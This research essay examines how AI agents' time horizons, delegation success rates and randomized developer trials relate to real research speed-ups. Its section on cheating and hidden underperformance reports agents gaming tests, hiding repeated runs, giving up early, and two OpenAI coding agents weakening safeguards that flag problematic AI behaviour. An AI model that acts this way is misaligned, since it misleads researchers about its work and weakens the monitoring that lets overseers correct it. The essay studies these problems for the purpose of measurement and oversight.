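Measured 80% horizons are shorter than a constant failure rate predicts. For GPT-5, METR measured a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, as tdko noted on LessWrong. A constant failure rate would have given 44 minutes at 80%. Kwa, West and colleagues found that the 50% horizon was four to six times as long as the 80% horizon, while a constant failure rate implies about three times.

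Hamilton's results persuaded Ord to abandon the assumption of a constant hazard rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord (2026) concludes that agents do better than the earlier model predicted on tasks longer than their 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones. But Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and METR's curve for another seven. The two curves nearly coincide at success rates between 20% and 80%, where most of the evidence is. Ord notes that the 99% horizon is one-twentieth as long on the Weibull curve as on METR's. Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at very high success rates could take more than 10,000 easy tasks, and METR's current suite has 228 tasks.

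Nguyen and Fithian raise a different problem for any model that assumes a fixed failure rate per minute. They used the data to estimate how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans, and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily again. Extending an agent's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

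The failure rate may also only appear to fall, because some tasks suit an agent better than others. If an agent had a half-life of 100 hours on half of all tasks and one hour on the other half, it would complete 75% of one-hour tasks and 47% of ten-hour tasks. Its success rate would drop by 25 points over the first hour and by only 28 over the next nine, so the agent would seem to become steadier as it worked, even though its failure rate on any given task never changed. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves like METR's can't distinguish these explanations. The ratios Kwa, West and colleagues measured are compatible with failure rates that fall, stay constant or even rise within a task.

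Repeated attempts at the same task provide more information, and Zhao found no evidence in them that failure rates fall as an agent works. For five leading models in METR's older data, failure rates seemed to rise. This could be because the agents' errors compound, or because tasks get harder for AI faster than they get longer for people. The result depends on assumptions that the data can't confirm, and in METR's newer data it also depends on how METR obtained the human completion times.

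If reliability differs mostly between tasks, a researcher who learns which tasks suit an agent can get much better results than the average suggests. In the imaginary case above, someone who delegated only the suitable ten-hour tasks would see a 93% success rate instead of 47%. However, researchers can't identify those tasks from a published horizon.

The 50% horizons are uncertain for strong models. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that plausible systematic errors in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction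 while changing the doubling time by less than 10%. Such errors are tolerable when forecasting the trend, but they matter to a researcher deciding whether to delegate an eight-hour job, because that decision depends on the length of the horizon.

### Success rates on delegated work at OpenAI

OpenAI has estimated how often its agents complete tasks from its own researchers without human intervention. For tasks that would take a human two to four hours, the estimated rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

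In the four-hour example, with perfect checking, this would take a researcher from roughly breaking even in March to working 1.3 times as fast in October. The true gain could be larger, because the agent may have finished some of the tasks outside the 46% after a short correction. That may be one reason OpenAI's researchers delegate so much work at success rates below 50%. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, overlooks this possibility by treating a 25% rate in the same data as a 75% failure rate.

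OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise in the success rate since March doesn't show how much the models improved. People who learn an agent's strengths can raise its success rate without any change in the model. OpenAI also found that researchers delegated longer and higher-level work during the year, which would tend to lower the rate. Better delegation still counts as uplift. But the 46% covers only the tasks researchers chose to delegate, and agents would presumably do worse on the rest.

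OpenAI used an updated method for the October comparison. In its September report, an AI agent judged whether each task had succeeded, and the company left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. This could make the agents being tested look better than they are, because a task whose outcome is unclear even to a dedicated judge is also likely to take a researcher a long time to check.

The differences between kinds of work are larger than the change over time. EconoTimes reports that, from August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model and delivers its answers. These rates don't show which kind of work saves more time when delegated. A missed problem in a training run can waste a lot of computing power, so a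 person may have to keep watching even if agents fail only 21% of the time. Serving code is often easier to test automatically, so a low success rate may be good enough.

These rates imply much shorter horizons than benchmarks do. Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's two October figures gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. This is a rough extrapolation from two points, but it is far below the 50% horizon of around 11 hours that METR's usual method gave GPT-5.6 Sol. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) reports that 80% horizons estimated from benchmark scores are 33 times those implied by OpenAI's internal data and 41 times those implied by Google's. Naam concludes that real research is far messier than the benchmarks.

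Messier tasks probably explain part of the gap between OpenAI's and METR's horizons, as do differences in how human time is measured. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the project, they assign the same job a much shorter time than METR would. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. A difference that large would leave a gap of roughly 2 to 7 times for messier tasks and stricter standards to explain. The two sets of horizons also measure slightly different things, because OpenAI uses tasks its researchers chose to delegate and counts a success only if nobody intervened.

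### Cheating and hidden underperformance

When an agent fails without cheating, the failure often takes little effort to catch, because the program crashes or the agent reports that it got stuck. When an agent cheats, the result looks like a success. For example, a researcher who saw only GPT-5.6 Sol's final score and write-up from InnovationEval would not have known about its repeated runs.

To catch cheating, somebody has to examine how the agent worked as well as what it produced. Suppose an agent passes the automatic tests on 80 tasks out of 100, but cheats on 10 of those 80. The researcher doesn't know which 10, so has to audit all 80. At half an hour each, the audits take 40 hours, or four hours for every cheat they uncover. If the agent cheated on only one task, finding it would still take 40 hours. Auditing everything would be worthwhile only if a single undetected cheat did more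 harm than losing those 40 hours, and a laboratory might sensibly audit a sample and accept some bad results.

Monitoring software can do some of the checking if agents can't interfere with it. EconoTimes also reports that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. A laboratory that uses automatic monitoring to save researchers' time therefore has to spend some of that time protecting the monitor.

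Underperformance can be harder to detect than cheating, because there may be no suspicious success to investigate. When an agent reports that an idea didn't work, the idea may have been bad, or the agent may have tested it badly or given up early. In Kirgis and colleagues' tabular-data project, the human authors could tell that the agent had given up too early because they had already worked on the same problem. A researcher without that experience would have to repeat some of the experiments, which would take nearly as long as doing the work by hand, or risk abandoning a good idea.

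## Randomized trials of developers working with and without AI

Briefing an AI, checking its work and fixing its mistakes are hard to time separately, but a trial can measure their combined effect. Experimenters randomly choose which tasks people may use AI for, then compare how long the tasks take. METR ran such a trial with experienced programmers in early 2025, and they took longer when they could use AI.

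### The 2025 trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, splitting up longer jobs where possible so that most tasks would take two hours or less. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for that task.

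On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any AI tool, or none if they didn't expect it to help. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or 3.7 Sonnet. Developers reported how long each task took, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for, and usually recorded their screens. METR paid them $150 an hour.

The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 of them with AI allowed. They took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39% longer). Beforehand, they forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had done so by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning were further off, predicting average cuts of 39% and 38%. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of 45 papers and reports on AI coding assistants, also found that perceived gains were more positive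 than objectively measured ones.

Most earlier studies had found that AI helped. Some used artificial tasks, such as writing a basic web server, which developers in one experiment finished 56% faster with AI. Others counted lines of code or pull requests, but AI can raise those counts by making code wordier or encouraging people to split a job into smaller pieces. METR's developers defined their tasks before random assignment, so writing more code couldn't make them look faster.

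METR estimated the effect of AI with the equation

log *T* = α + β*A* + δ log *F* + ε

Here *T* is the time a task took, *A* is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and *F* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The constant α sets the baseline, δ measures how strongly actual times rise with forecasts, and ε covers everything else that affects the time. β is the average change in the logarithm of the time when AI is allowed, for tasks with the same forecast. The percentage change in time is e^β − 1, so a 19% increase corresponds to a β of about 0.17. Because the equation uses logarithms, a task that takes 20% longer than expected counts the same whether it is short or long.

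The forecasts matter because the coin flips happened to assign slightly harder tasks to be done with AI. Developers expected these tasks to take 116 minutes on average without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the others. The tasks done with AI took 34% longer on average, and adjusting for the forecasts reduced this difference to 19%. Developers made their forecasts before the coin flip, so its outcome couldn't have influenced them.

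### Why AI slowed these developers down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations. They found evidence for five and against six, and the evidence on the other ten was mixed or missing.

The slowdown doesn't seem to come from faulty measurement. On the tasks with usable recordings, it was 25% when time was measured by the length of the recordings and 24% when developers reported it themselves. Labelled recordings of 54 tasks showed only three cases of forbidden AI use. Developers who used similar editors with and without AI were still 24% slower with AI. Reviewers hadn't finished with 27 tasks, but even extreme assumptions about how long the remaining changes would take gave slowdowns of 14% to 23%.

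One likely cause was that the AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and over half said they often had to make major changes to the code they accepted. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. The AI also handled the projects' size and complexity poorly, and it lacked unwritten knowledge, such as why a strange line of code was needed to support older software.

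The developers' expertise also made AI less useful to them, as they slowed down more on tasks where they rated themselves as experienced. This fits the break-even rule for delegation, because an expert does the job faster but may not brief the agent or check its work any faster. If briefing and checking take half an hour, an agent needs to succeed only 12.5% of the time to help a newcomer who would need four hours for the job, but 50% of the time to help a maintainer who would need one hour.

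The fifth likely cause is that the developers were too optimistic about AI. Unlike the earlier causes, this helps explain why they kept using it when they were free to stop. But they mainly overestimated the overall benefit, and they did identify tasks that suited AI better. AI didn't slow them down on tasks where they predicted it would save at least a third of the time. Some may also have kept using it because it made the work easier, and 69% continued to use Cursor after the trial.

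There is little evidence on whether practice with AI tools makes developers faster. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but the developers' results didn't clearly improve over the first 50 hours of use. The one developer with more than 50 hours seemed to be about 25% faster with AI. After publication, another developer told METR that they had started with over 100 hours, and adding their results brought the estimated speed-up for experienced users to roughly zero. Becker and colleagues warn against relying on any of these comparisons alone, because each divides an already small sample.

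Most of the work took place in February and March 2025, so the 19% slowdown applies to tools that are now long out of date. It also applies to developers working on mature projects they knew very well. Becker and colleagues expected that more reliable AI could speed up these developers on the same projects. The trial still shows that a model can do well on coding benchmarks while slowing down skilled developers, and that they may not notice.

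### The follow-up

In August 2025 METR began a second trial. Ten of the original developers returned, and 47 new ones joined from a wider range of projects, some smaller and less mature. The participants worked on more than 800 tasks. During the year, many open-source developers had started using agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, announced in February 2026 that they no longer trusted the method. METR (2026) published the estimates anyway:

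| Developers | Change in task time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 trial, all 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Follow-up, 10 returning | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Follow-up, 47 new | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Taking 18% less time means working about 1.2 times as fast, and 4% less means 1.04 times. Both intervals include no effect and a small slowdown. Six of the original developers didn't return, so the change from 19% longer to 18% shorter doesn't compare exactly the same people.

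The smaller gain among the new developers is surprising. If maturity and size made projects unsuitable for AI in the first trial, developers with newer and smaller projects should have gained more. The two intervals overlap so much that the difference could be due to chance, and the returning developers may also have been unusual.

### How withholding AI biases a trial

Trials of this kind measure AI's contribution by having people do some of their work without it. By late 2025, more developers were unwilling to do half of their tasks without AI, so METR lost people who expected AI to help them most. If they were right, the trial underestimates the speed-up for developers as a whole.

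Between 30% and 50% of the developers who took part told METR that they hadn't submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI would save 5% of the time on seven of them and 60% on the other three, or 21.5% overall. If the developer withholds those three from the trial, the trial will measure a saving of only 5%. Random assignment can't correct this, because the developer removed the tasks before it took place.

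The withheld tasks probably had larger time savings than the ones METR saw. People withheld them because of what they expected from AI. The first trial showed that such expectations can be badly wrong, but people in that trial could still identify tasks on which AI did relatively well.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to put up with working without AI. The pay cut probably made both kinds of selection worse and so lowered the estimate further. It also makes the refusals harder to interpret, since some may reflect the lower pay more than better tools. Based on its interviews and surveys, METR believes higher expectations of AI were the main reason for the refusals.

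Some participants were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If they abandoned the tasks that were slowest without AI, the tasks they finished would make working without AI look faster than it was. This would also hide some of the speed-up from AI.

Developers often worked on something else while an agent ran, which made their time on each task hard to record. Counting all the time an agent ran made AI look too slow, because developers spent some of that time on other work. Counting only the minutes spent writing prompts may have left out the time lost in switching between jobs, making AI look too fast.

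Some developers said the quality of their work differed too, including how many tests and how much documentation they wrote. The trial would therefore understate AI's benefit if developers wrote extra tests with it, or overstate the benefit if they wrote worse code. Developers also told METR that they now chose different kinds of work to suit agents' strengths. A trial of their usual tasks leaves out that work, and the time AI saves on it may again exceed the work's value.

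METR concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound for these developers. It added that selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, although the missing people may include the heaviest users of AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that the new data suggest "material acceleration", which the intervals alone don't justify. The case for a substantial speed-up also depends on the likely direction of the biases and on developers' own reports, and developers in the first trial had misjudged even whether AI helped them.

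### Reanalyses of the two trials

The forum writer TFD used published data from METR's follow-up experiment to look for larger gains among particular developers and tasks. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* reports an average time saving of 6% across the whole sample. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The developer who benefited most saved an estimated 25%.

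TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and resembled the ones that gained most, which raised the overall saving to around 20%. TFD deliberately leaned towards high figures, choosing the one-hour cutoff partly because it produced a larger difference. But the true figure could still be higher, because the missing tasks may have had bigger savings than any METR observed. For example, AI saves 90% of the time on a job that takes 20 hours without it and 2 with it, and no adjustment based on the remaining tasks can show how common such jobs are.

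A separate reanalysis of the 2025 trial considered how the result might differ with other developers, projects or ways of measuring time. METR's interval from 2% to 39% doesn't account for these differences. A single trial can't show how much results vary between trials, so the reanalysis estimated that variation from collections of medical and economic trials.

With the economic trials as a guide, the average effect of early-2025 AI on working time could plausibly have ranged from a 55% cut to a 193% increase. Even the narrowest range, based on medical trials, ran from a 29% cut to a 70% increase. The probability that AI slowed people down on average was between 66% and 79%, depending on the assumptions.

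These exact ranges deserve little weight because medical trials may be a poor guide to programming tools. The estimate for METR's own 16 developers barely changed. The reanalysis mostly weakens the case for generalising from those developers to others, and it applies equally to generalising from a single trial with a positive result.

### What the trials imply for AI laboratories

METR ran these trials largely to learn whether AI speeds up AI research. Open-source maintainers are an imperfect substitute for a laboratory's staff, and the most obvious difference is skill with AI tools. People who build language models probably know better than most developers how to prompt them and when to distrust them. The first trial found little sign that 50 hours of practice helped, but many laboratory staff have used these tools for far longer, so the trial can't rule out large gains from long experience.

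According to one former employee, OpenAI's codebase is large, like the trial's projects, but many of the people working on it are new, few understand all of it, and it has no uniform style guidelines. Becker and colleagues' explanation of the slowdown implies that AI would help more at OpenAI than in the trial, because newcomers spend longer finding the right file and looser standards mean AI's code needs less cleaning up. Looser standards can also let serious faults through, however.

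Averages can also hide important gains. Suppose one researcher in a group of ten produces half of the group's valuable results. If AI doubles that person's output and does nothing for the others, the average gain per person is 10%, but the group's output rises by 50%. TFD's estimates show that gains vary between developers, although the largest was modest and the people most committed to AI were probably missing from the sample. It is also unclear whether the most productive researchers would gain the most, since familiarity with the work made AI less useful in the first trial.

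The tasks probably limit how well the trials' results apply to AI research more than the participants do. Two-hour bug fixes are a normal part of engineering at an AI lab, but the trials didn't cover choosing experiments, waiting for them to run or interpreting the results. A speed-up or slowdown on the trial tasks might therefore not carry over to research. For that reason, the 2025 result doesn't conflict with METR's later finding that capabilities at Anthropic were progressing about twice as fast as before. The later finding also concerns newer tools and a different outcome.

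### Comparing newer models with older ones

To fix the design, METR considered paying more for shorter, more intensive experiments, or giving everyone the same task so that nobody could withhold tasks that suit AI. It also considered assigning each person to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it. That would make developers less selective about which tasks they submit, but even more people might refuse to join, and the trial would need more participants to detect the same effect.

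Experimenters can avoid most of the refusals by giving everyone AI and varying only the model. In June 2026 a US export control directive created something close to this experiment by cutting off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Nobody could opt out of the suspension. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 and compared them with 8,908 who had used Claude Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Most of the Fable 5 users' work moved to Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder coding benchmark in the style of SWE-bench.

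Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by 1.4 percentage points (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3). Hua also found that developers who switched to newer models during 2026 had 2.4% more pull requests merged per week than those who didn't (interval −4.9% to +10.2%).

A higher benchmark score therefore came with no clear gain in finished work, but the measure could easily have missed one. Before Fable 5's release, its future users were already getting 93% of their pull requests merged within a week, which left little room for improvement. In 95% of a sample of pull requests, the developer who wrote the code also merged it, so a merge seldom meant that anyone else had judged the code. A developer who used Fable 5 to solve a much harder problem in one pull request would also have looked no more productive.

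METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that used a score instead of merges as its outcome measure. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud gave every participant the same task of making a fine-tuning script run faster, which closely resembles one of RE-Bench's environments. They randomly assigned people to Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and allowed eight hours of active human work. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour results of those using Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

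This is much closer to AI research than fixing bugs in open-source libraries, and participants couldn't withhold a task or avoid AI-free work. But the pilot had no group without AI, so the 1.8 figure measures the gain from using a newer model. The gain over working by hand could be much larger. The task was also scored automatically, and agents already do best on that kind of work.

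## Autonomous scores and human uplift measured on the same tasks

Suppose a researcher spends 100 hours on a project, 70 of them writing code, running experiments and debugging, and 30 deciding what to test and what the results mean. An agent that is good at the first kind of work but has poor judgement will fail whenever it has to do the whole project alone, so it scores zero on such projects. But if the researcher makes the decisions and the agent cuts the other 70 hours to 20, the project takes 50 hours and the researcher works twice as fast.

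Conversely, an agent with a high autonomous score may bring little uplift if an expert could do the job in about the time it takes to brief the agent and check its work. Uplift also depends on which problems the agent can solve. If the expert already solves 95% of them, including every one the agent solves, the agent may save time but can't raise the share solved. An agent with a much lower score could raise that share to 100% if it solved the 5% the expert can't.

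### Paleka's argument

In *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration*, Daniel Paleka objects to forecasting AI research by waiting for agents' tasks to grow into whole research projects. Whole projects depend on taste and on coming up with ideas, and Paleka argues that nobody really knows how to train a model for these. A laboratory could reward a model for ideas that turn out well, but such rewards are rare and arrive late because someone must first write the code, run the experiment and read the result.

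Models are easier to train for many of a researcher's other tasks. Paleka's list includes turning instructions into code, working out what a researcher meant, fixing minor faults in running experiments, finding bugs, spotting anomalies in data and flagging runs that go wrong. These tasks take a lot of time, and a laboratory can produce many examples of them with known right answers. It can also record what its researchers type and train a model to imitate them. Doing these tasks faster shortens the wait between having an idea and learning whether it works, and requires no new discovery in machine learning. Paleka concludes that laboratories that want to speed up are probably working on these tasks, and that tests of autonomous research won't show how fast they are accelerating.

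The evidence from 2026 supports much of this. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did nearly all the engineering for two projects and still produced papers that the experts rejected. A researcher with better judgement could have used that engineering. Agents could therefore score low on whole projects and still speed up research a lot.

The claim that it says *nothing* about acceleration is too strong, though. In the 100-hour project, the researcher still spends 30 hours on decisions, so even an agent that did everything else instantly couldn't make the researcher more than 3.3 times as fast. If a share *q* of the work still takes a person as long as before, and AI makes the rest *k* times as fast, the speed-up is

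1 / (*q* + (1 − *q*)/*k*),

which can never exceed 1/*q*. A tenfold speed-up requires *q* to be below a tenth. When agents keep failing at whole projects because of poor judgement, this is evidence that *q* isn't close to zero, although it doesn't reveal how large *q* is. The limit is also not completely rigid, because a researcher who can test ten ideas cheaply may spend less time choosing between them.

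Paleka's argument is also limited to scores on whole projects. Benchmarks test some of the jobs on the list, such as writing and debugging code, and scores on those jobs are some evidence of uplift. The argument applies only while agents cannot reliably complete whole projects. If they could, a researcher would only need to brief them and check the results, so a high score would be strong evidence of a large speed-up.

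### Comparing people, AI and both together

To measure how autonomous scores relate to uplift, experimenters can give the same tasks to people working alone, AI working alone, and people working with AI. All three groups need the same instructions and scoring rule. Subtracting the score of people alone from the score of people with AI gives the uplift, and subtracting the score of AI alone instead gives what the person still contributes. Repeating the trial with several models would give an autonomous score and an uplift for each.

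Chan and colleagues recommend that companies use randomised comparisons of people and AI to track the automation of research, but note that these take much more effort than ordinary evaluations. Most studies leave out at least one of the three arms: people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. RE-Bench compared people alone with AI alone, while the 2025 developer trial compared people with and without AI. The people-alone arm has since become harder to run because many developers refuse to work without AI. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that models' abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. If an agent already gets nearly full marks alone, the task can't show whether a person would have improved its work.

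Outside AI research, enough experiments have included an AI-alone arm for researchers to pool the results. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) does this with a system that adds new studies as they appear. In these experiments, people with AI did worse on average than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations (95% interval 0.18 to 0.52). If results follow a bell curve, a typical human–AI combination would rank at about the 36th percentile of the better performer's results.

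People may still do better with AI than without it. If people score 50 alone, AI scores 80 alone, and people with AI score 70, then AI has raised people's scores by 20 points, but the combination scores 10 points below AI alone. A laboratory in that position would do better to let the agent work alone, but a trial that only compared people with and without AI would not show this. The pooled experiments cover many kinds of work, however, so the average may not apply to machine-learning research.

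### An agent on the developer trial's repositories

METR came close to adding an agent-only arm to its 2025 developer trial. For its *Research Update* (2025), METR gave 18 issues from two of the trial's code repositories to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models that the trial's developers had mostly used. Fifteen issues came from stdlib-js, which has 8 million lines of code, and three from hypothesis, which has 100,000. Human maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue, and 1.3 hours on average. METR read all the issue descriptions and judged that none required private knowledge.

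METR first ran the tests that each issue's human author had written, which the agent hadn't seen. The agent passed them 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR then read 15 of the agent's attempts and judged that none could be merged into the project without substantial extra work, including the four that had passed the tests.

All four of those attempts lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor documentation, three had problems with formatting or similar rules, and two had other weaknesses in the code. One had a fault in its main function that the authors' tests had missed. The other problems were about as common among attempts that passed the authors' tests as among those that failed. Many were probably easy to fix individually, but all 15 attempts had at least three of the five kinds of fault that METR looked for.

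Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 38% success rate is close to what its time horizon would predict. Its 50% horizon was about an hour, and if its 80% horizon was a fifth of that, METR's curve gives it about a 44% chance of completing a 1.3-hour task. METR concludes that the core functionality was no harder to write in these tasks than in its usual tasks of about an hour. The horizon seems to have been accurate for what it measured, yet developers in the trial took 19% longer when they used tools of the same generation.

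METR also estimated how long a person would need to make the agent's attempts mergeable. The average was 42 minutes, or 26 minutes for attempts that had passed the tests. Doing the work by hand took 78 minutes, 36 minutes longer than fixing an average attempt. A developer who briefed the agent, read its code and found the faults in less than 36 minutes would therefore have saved time by using an agent that never produced a mergeable change.

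The developers in the trial lost time, so either these other steps took longer than 36 minutes or the repair estimates were too low. The estimates quite likely were too low. METR calls them very rough, and the people who made them could compare each attempt with a finished human solution, which a developer doing the task for the first time wouldn't have. The two studies also aren't perfectly comparable, because the trial's developers mostly worked in an AI code editor and could intervene at any point, while the agent worked alone.

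Both projects also have strict standards, and METR spent only a few hours improving the agent's instructions. In a later METR study, maintainers would have merged roughly half of the SWE-bench edits that passed the tests, so the result of zero out of 15 shouldn't be applied to newer models or other projects.

### Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 on one script

In METR's pilot, people using Claude Fable 5 to speed up a fine-tuning script worked 1.8 times as fast as those using Claude Opus 4.6, measured by the time they needed to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result. Comparing the groups' scores after the same working time could give a quite different picture. If every doubling of working time adds 10 points, for example, a group that works 1.8 times as fast would finish only 8 or 9 points ahead. The speed-up also depends on the target, and might have been larger or smaller for the Opus 4.6 group's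 two-hour result. It might have been smaller if Fable 5 mainly helps once the obvious improvements have run out.

Fable 5's uplift over working by hand depends on how much Opus 4.6 helped. If Opus 4.6 made people twice as fast on this script, Fable 5 made them 3.6 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 slowed them down as much as the tools in the 2025 trial did, Fable 5 made them about 1.5 times as fast. Separating the people's contribution from the models' would also require each model's result on the same script without human help.

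The pilot covers one task, and METR published it as a research note, which gets less review than its main research. The pilot timed only people's active work, so the 1.8 figure doesn't show whether one model ran for longer unattended or cost more to use. Those differences matter more to a laboratory deciding how to use its processors than to someone measuring researchers' time.

The Remote Labor Index, which covers both models, tests agents on freelance projects such as floor plans and web apps. Human judges compare each result with a paid professional's. According to Human Progress' *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a repost of results from the Center for AI Safety, Fable 5's work was at least as good as the professional's on 16.1% of projects, against 4.17% for Opus 4.6. Fable 5's success rate was nearly four times as high, while people using it on the script worked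 1.8 times as fast. Part of the gap in scores may come from the newer models' stronger agent software.

Depending on the benchmark, results could support a claim that Fable 5 is barely better than Claude Opus 4.8 or twice as good. Opus 4.8 was released between the pilot's two models. Hua reports that Fable 5 led it by 10.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, 6.4 on SWE-bench Verified and only 1.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of difficult command-line tasks. Hua attributes the small lead on Terminal-Bench largely to safety refusals, after which one in five of Fable 5's runs fell back to Opus 4.8. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5 scored about twice as high as Opus 4.8.

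Refusals could affect uplift as well as scores. If Anthropic's limits on Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research applied to any of the pilot's runs, a laboratory's own researchers could get more than a 1.8-fold uplift from an unrestricted version of the model.

### Other comparisons in machine-learning and technical work

Hua's study of pull requests covers more pairs of models than METR's pilot. Besides the suspension of Fable 5, it includes six upgrades for which Anthropic published SWE-Bench Pro scores for both the old and the new model. The newer model scored between 5 and 18 points higher. The share of pull requests merged within a week did not change by a statistically significant amount in any of the six upgrades, and it fell slightly in five. Pooling the five upgrades in the main analysis gives a change of −0.9 percentage points, with an interval from −1.9 to +0.2.

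As with the suspension, the merge rate had little room to rise. But Hua also suggests that developers may mostly give agents work that the older model could already do, in which case even a better measure might show no gain. Hua cites a survey of 132 engineers and researchers at Anthropic in which more than half said they could fully hand over at most 20% of their work. A new model scores higher on a benchmark by solving problems that the old model failed. If developers don't delegate problems like those, the higher score brings no uplift until they start to. Hua found no sign of such a change in the weeks after the upgrades, but that may have been too short a time for new habits to form.

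Hua also cites an experiment by Merali in which people used different models for consulting, data analysis and management tasks. Each year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8%, a speed-up of less than 1.1x. METR measured a speed-up of 1.8x between two models released four months apart. The difference probably comes largely from the tasks, because agents are unusually well suited to working on a training script that a program can time. An average uplift per year of progress would hide this variation between tasks.

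People and AI also worked together in AgentDS, a data-science competition with industry-specific problems. *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) concludes that the combination beat either alone. In the successful teams, people proposed an approach, AI quickly implemented it, and people worked out why the results were unsatisfactory and what to try next. Paleka recommends this kind of cooperation. However, contestants chose how to use AI, and those who used it most skilfully may also have been the best data scientists, so the result is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would give. It still shows that the negative average in *AutoAnalysis* needn't apply to technical work where people know things the model doesn't.

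*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a randomised trial on work closer to AI research. Five people reproduced results from 20 papers in machine learning and social science, with and without an agent running GPT-5.4. The experimenters told the agent to ask the person for help if it was still stuck after two or three attempts. This makes the trial a better test of cooperation than an ordinary benchmark, in which an agent that gets stuck fails. But the five participants were also co-authors of the study and had helped choose the papers, so they knew what was being tested. Such a small group also can't represent researchers in general.

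Public contests to train a small model as fast as possible provide plenty of autonomous scores but no measure of uplift to compare them with, because they don't record how many hours people spent on their entries or how much AI helped them. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports one such test with an image classifier. Fable improved on the best previous solution, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 started from an older one and gained mostly by shortening the training from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75. This difference may help explain why Fable 5 was more useful in METR's pilot, where the task was also to reduce running time. In a contest to train a small language model in fewer steps, Prime Intellect, an AI company, started its agents from a solution that needed 3,290 steps, when the latest claimed record was 2,600. One GPT-5.5 run reached 3,234,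 which is 8% of the way to that record.

### What a few matched results can show

Three of these comparisons pair a difference in AI with a difference in people's work:

| Comparison | AI working alone | People working with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early-2025 tools and no AI | 38% passed tests, 0 of 15 mergeable | 19% longer per task |
| Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 | 4.17% and 16.1% on the Remote Labor Index | 1.8 times as fast on one script |
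| Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | 69.2% and 80.0% on SWE-Bench Pro | 1.4 points more pull requests merged within a week, possibly by chance |

These results show that a substantial benchmark score doesn't always bring a speed-up. They can't establish how uplift rises with scores, because each row uses a different test and a different measure of people's work, and only the first row compares people with and without AI. Repeating one of these trials might also give a very different result, as *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* found for the 2025 trial.

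The pilot's result fits very different forecasts. One possible rule is that each doubling of the Remote Labor Index score makes people 1.35 times as fast, and another is that each extra 10 points makes them 1.64 times as fast. Both rules give exactly the 1.8 that METR measured. For a future model with twice Fable 5's score, the first rule predicts a further speed-up of 1.35 and the second predicts 2.2. Testing a third model would help to choose between the rules, if people used it on the same script under the same conditions.

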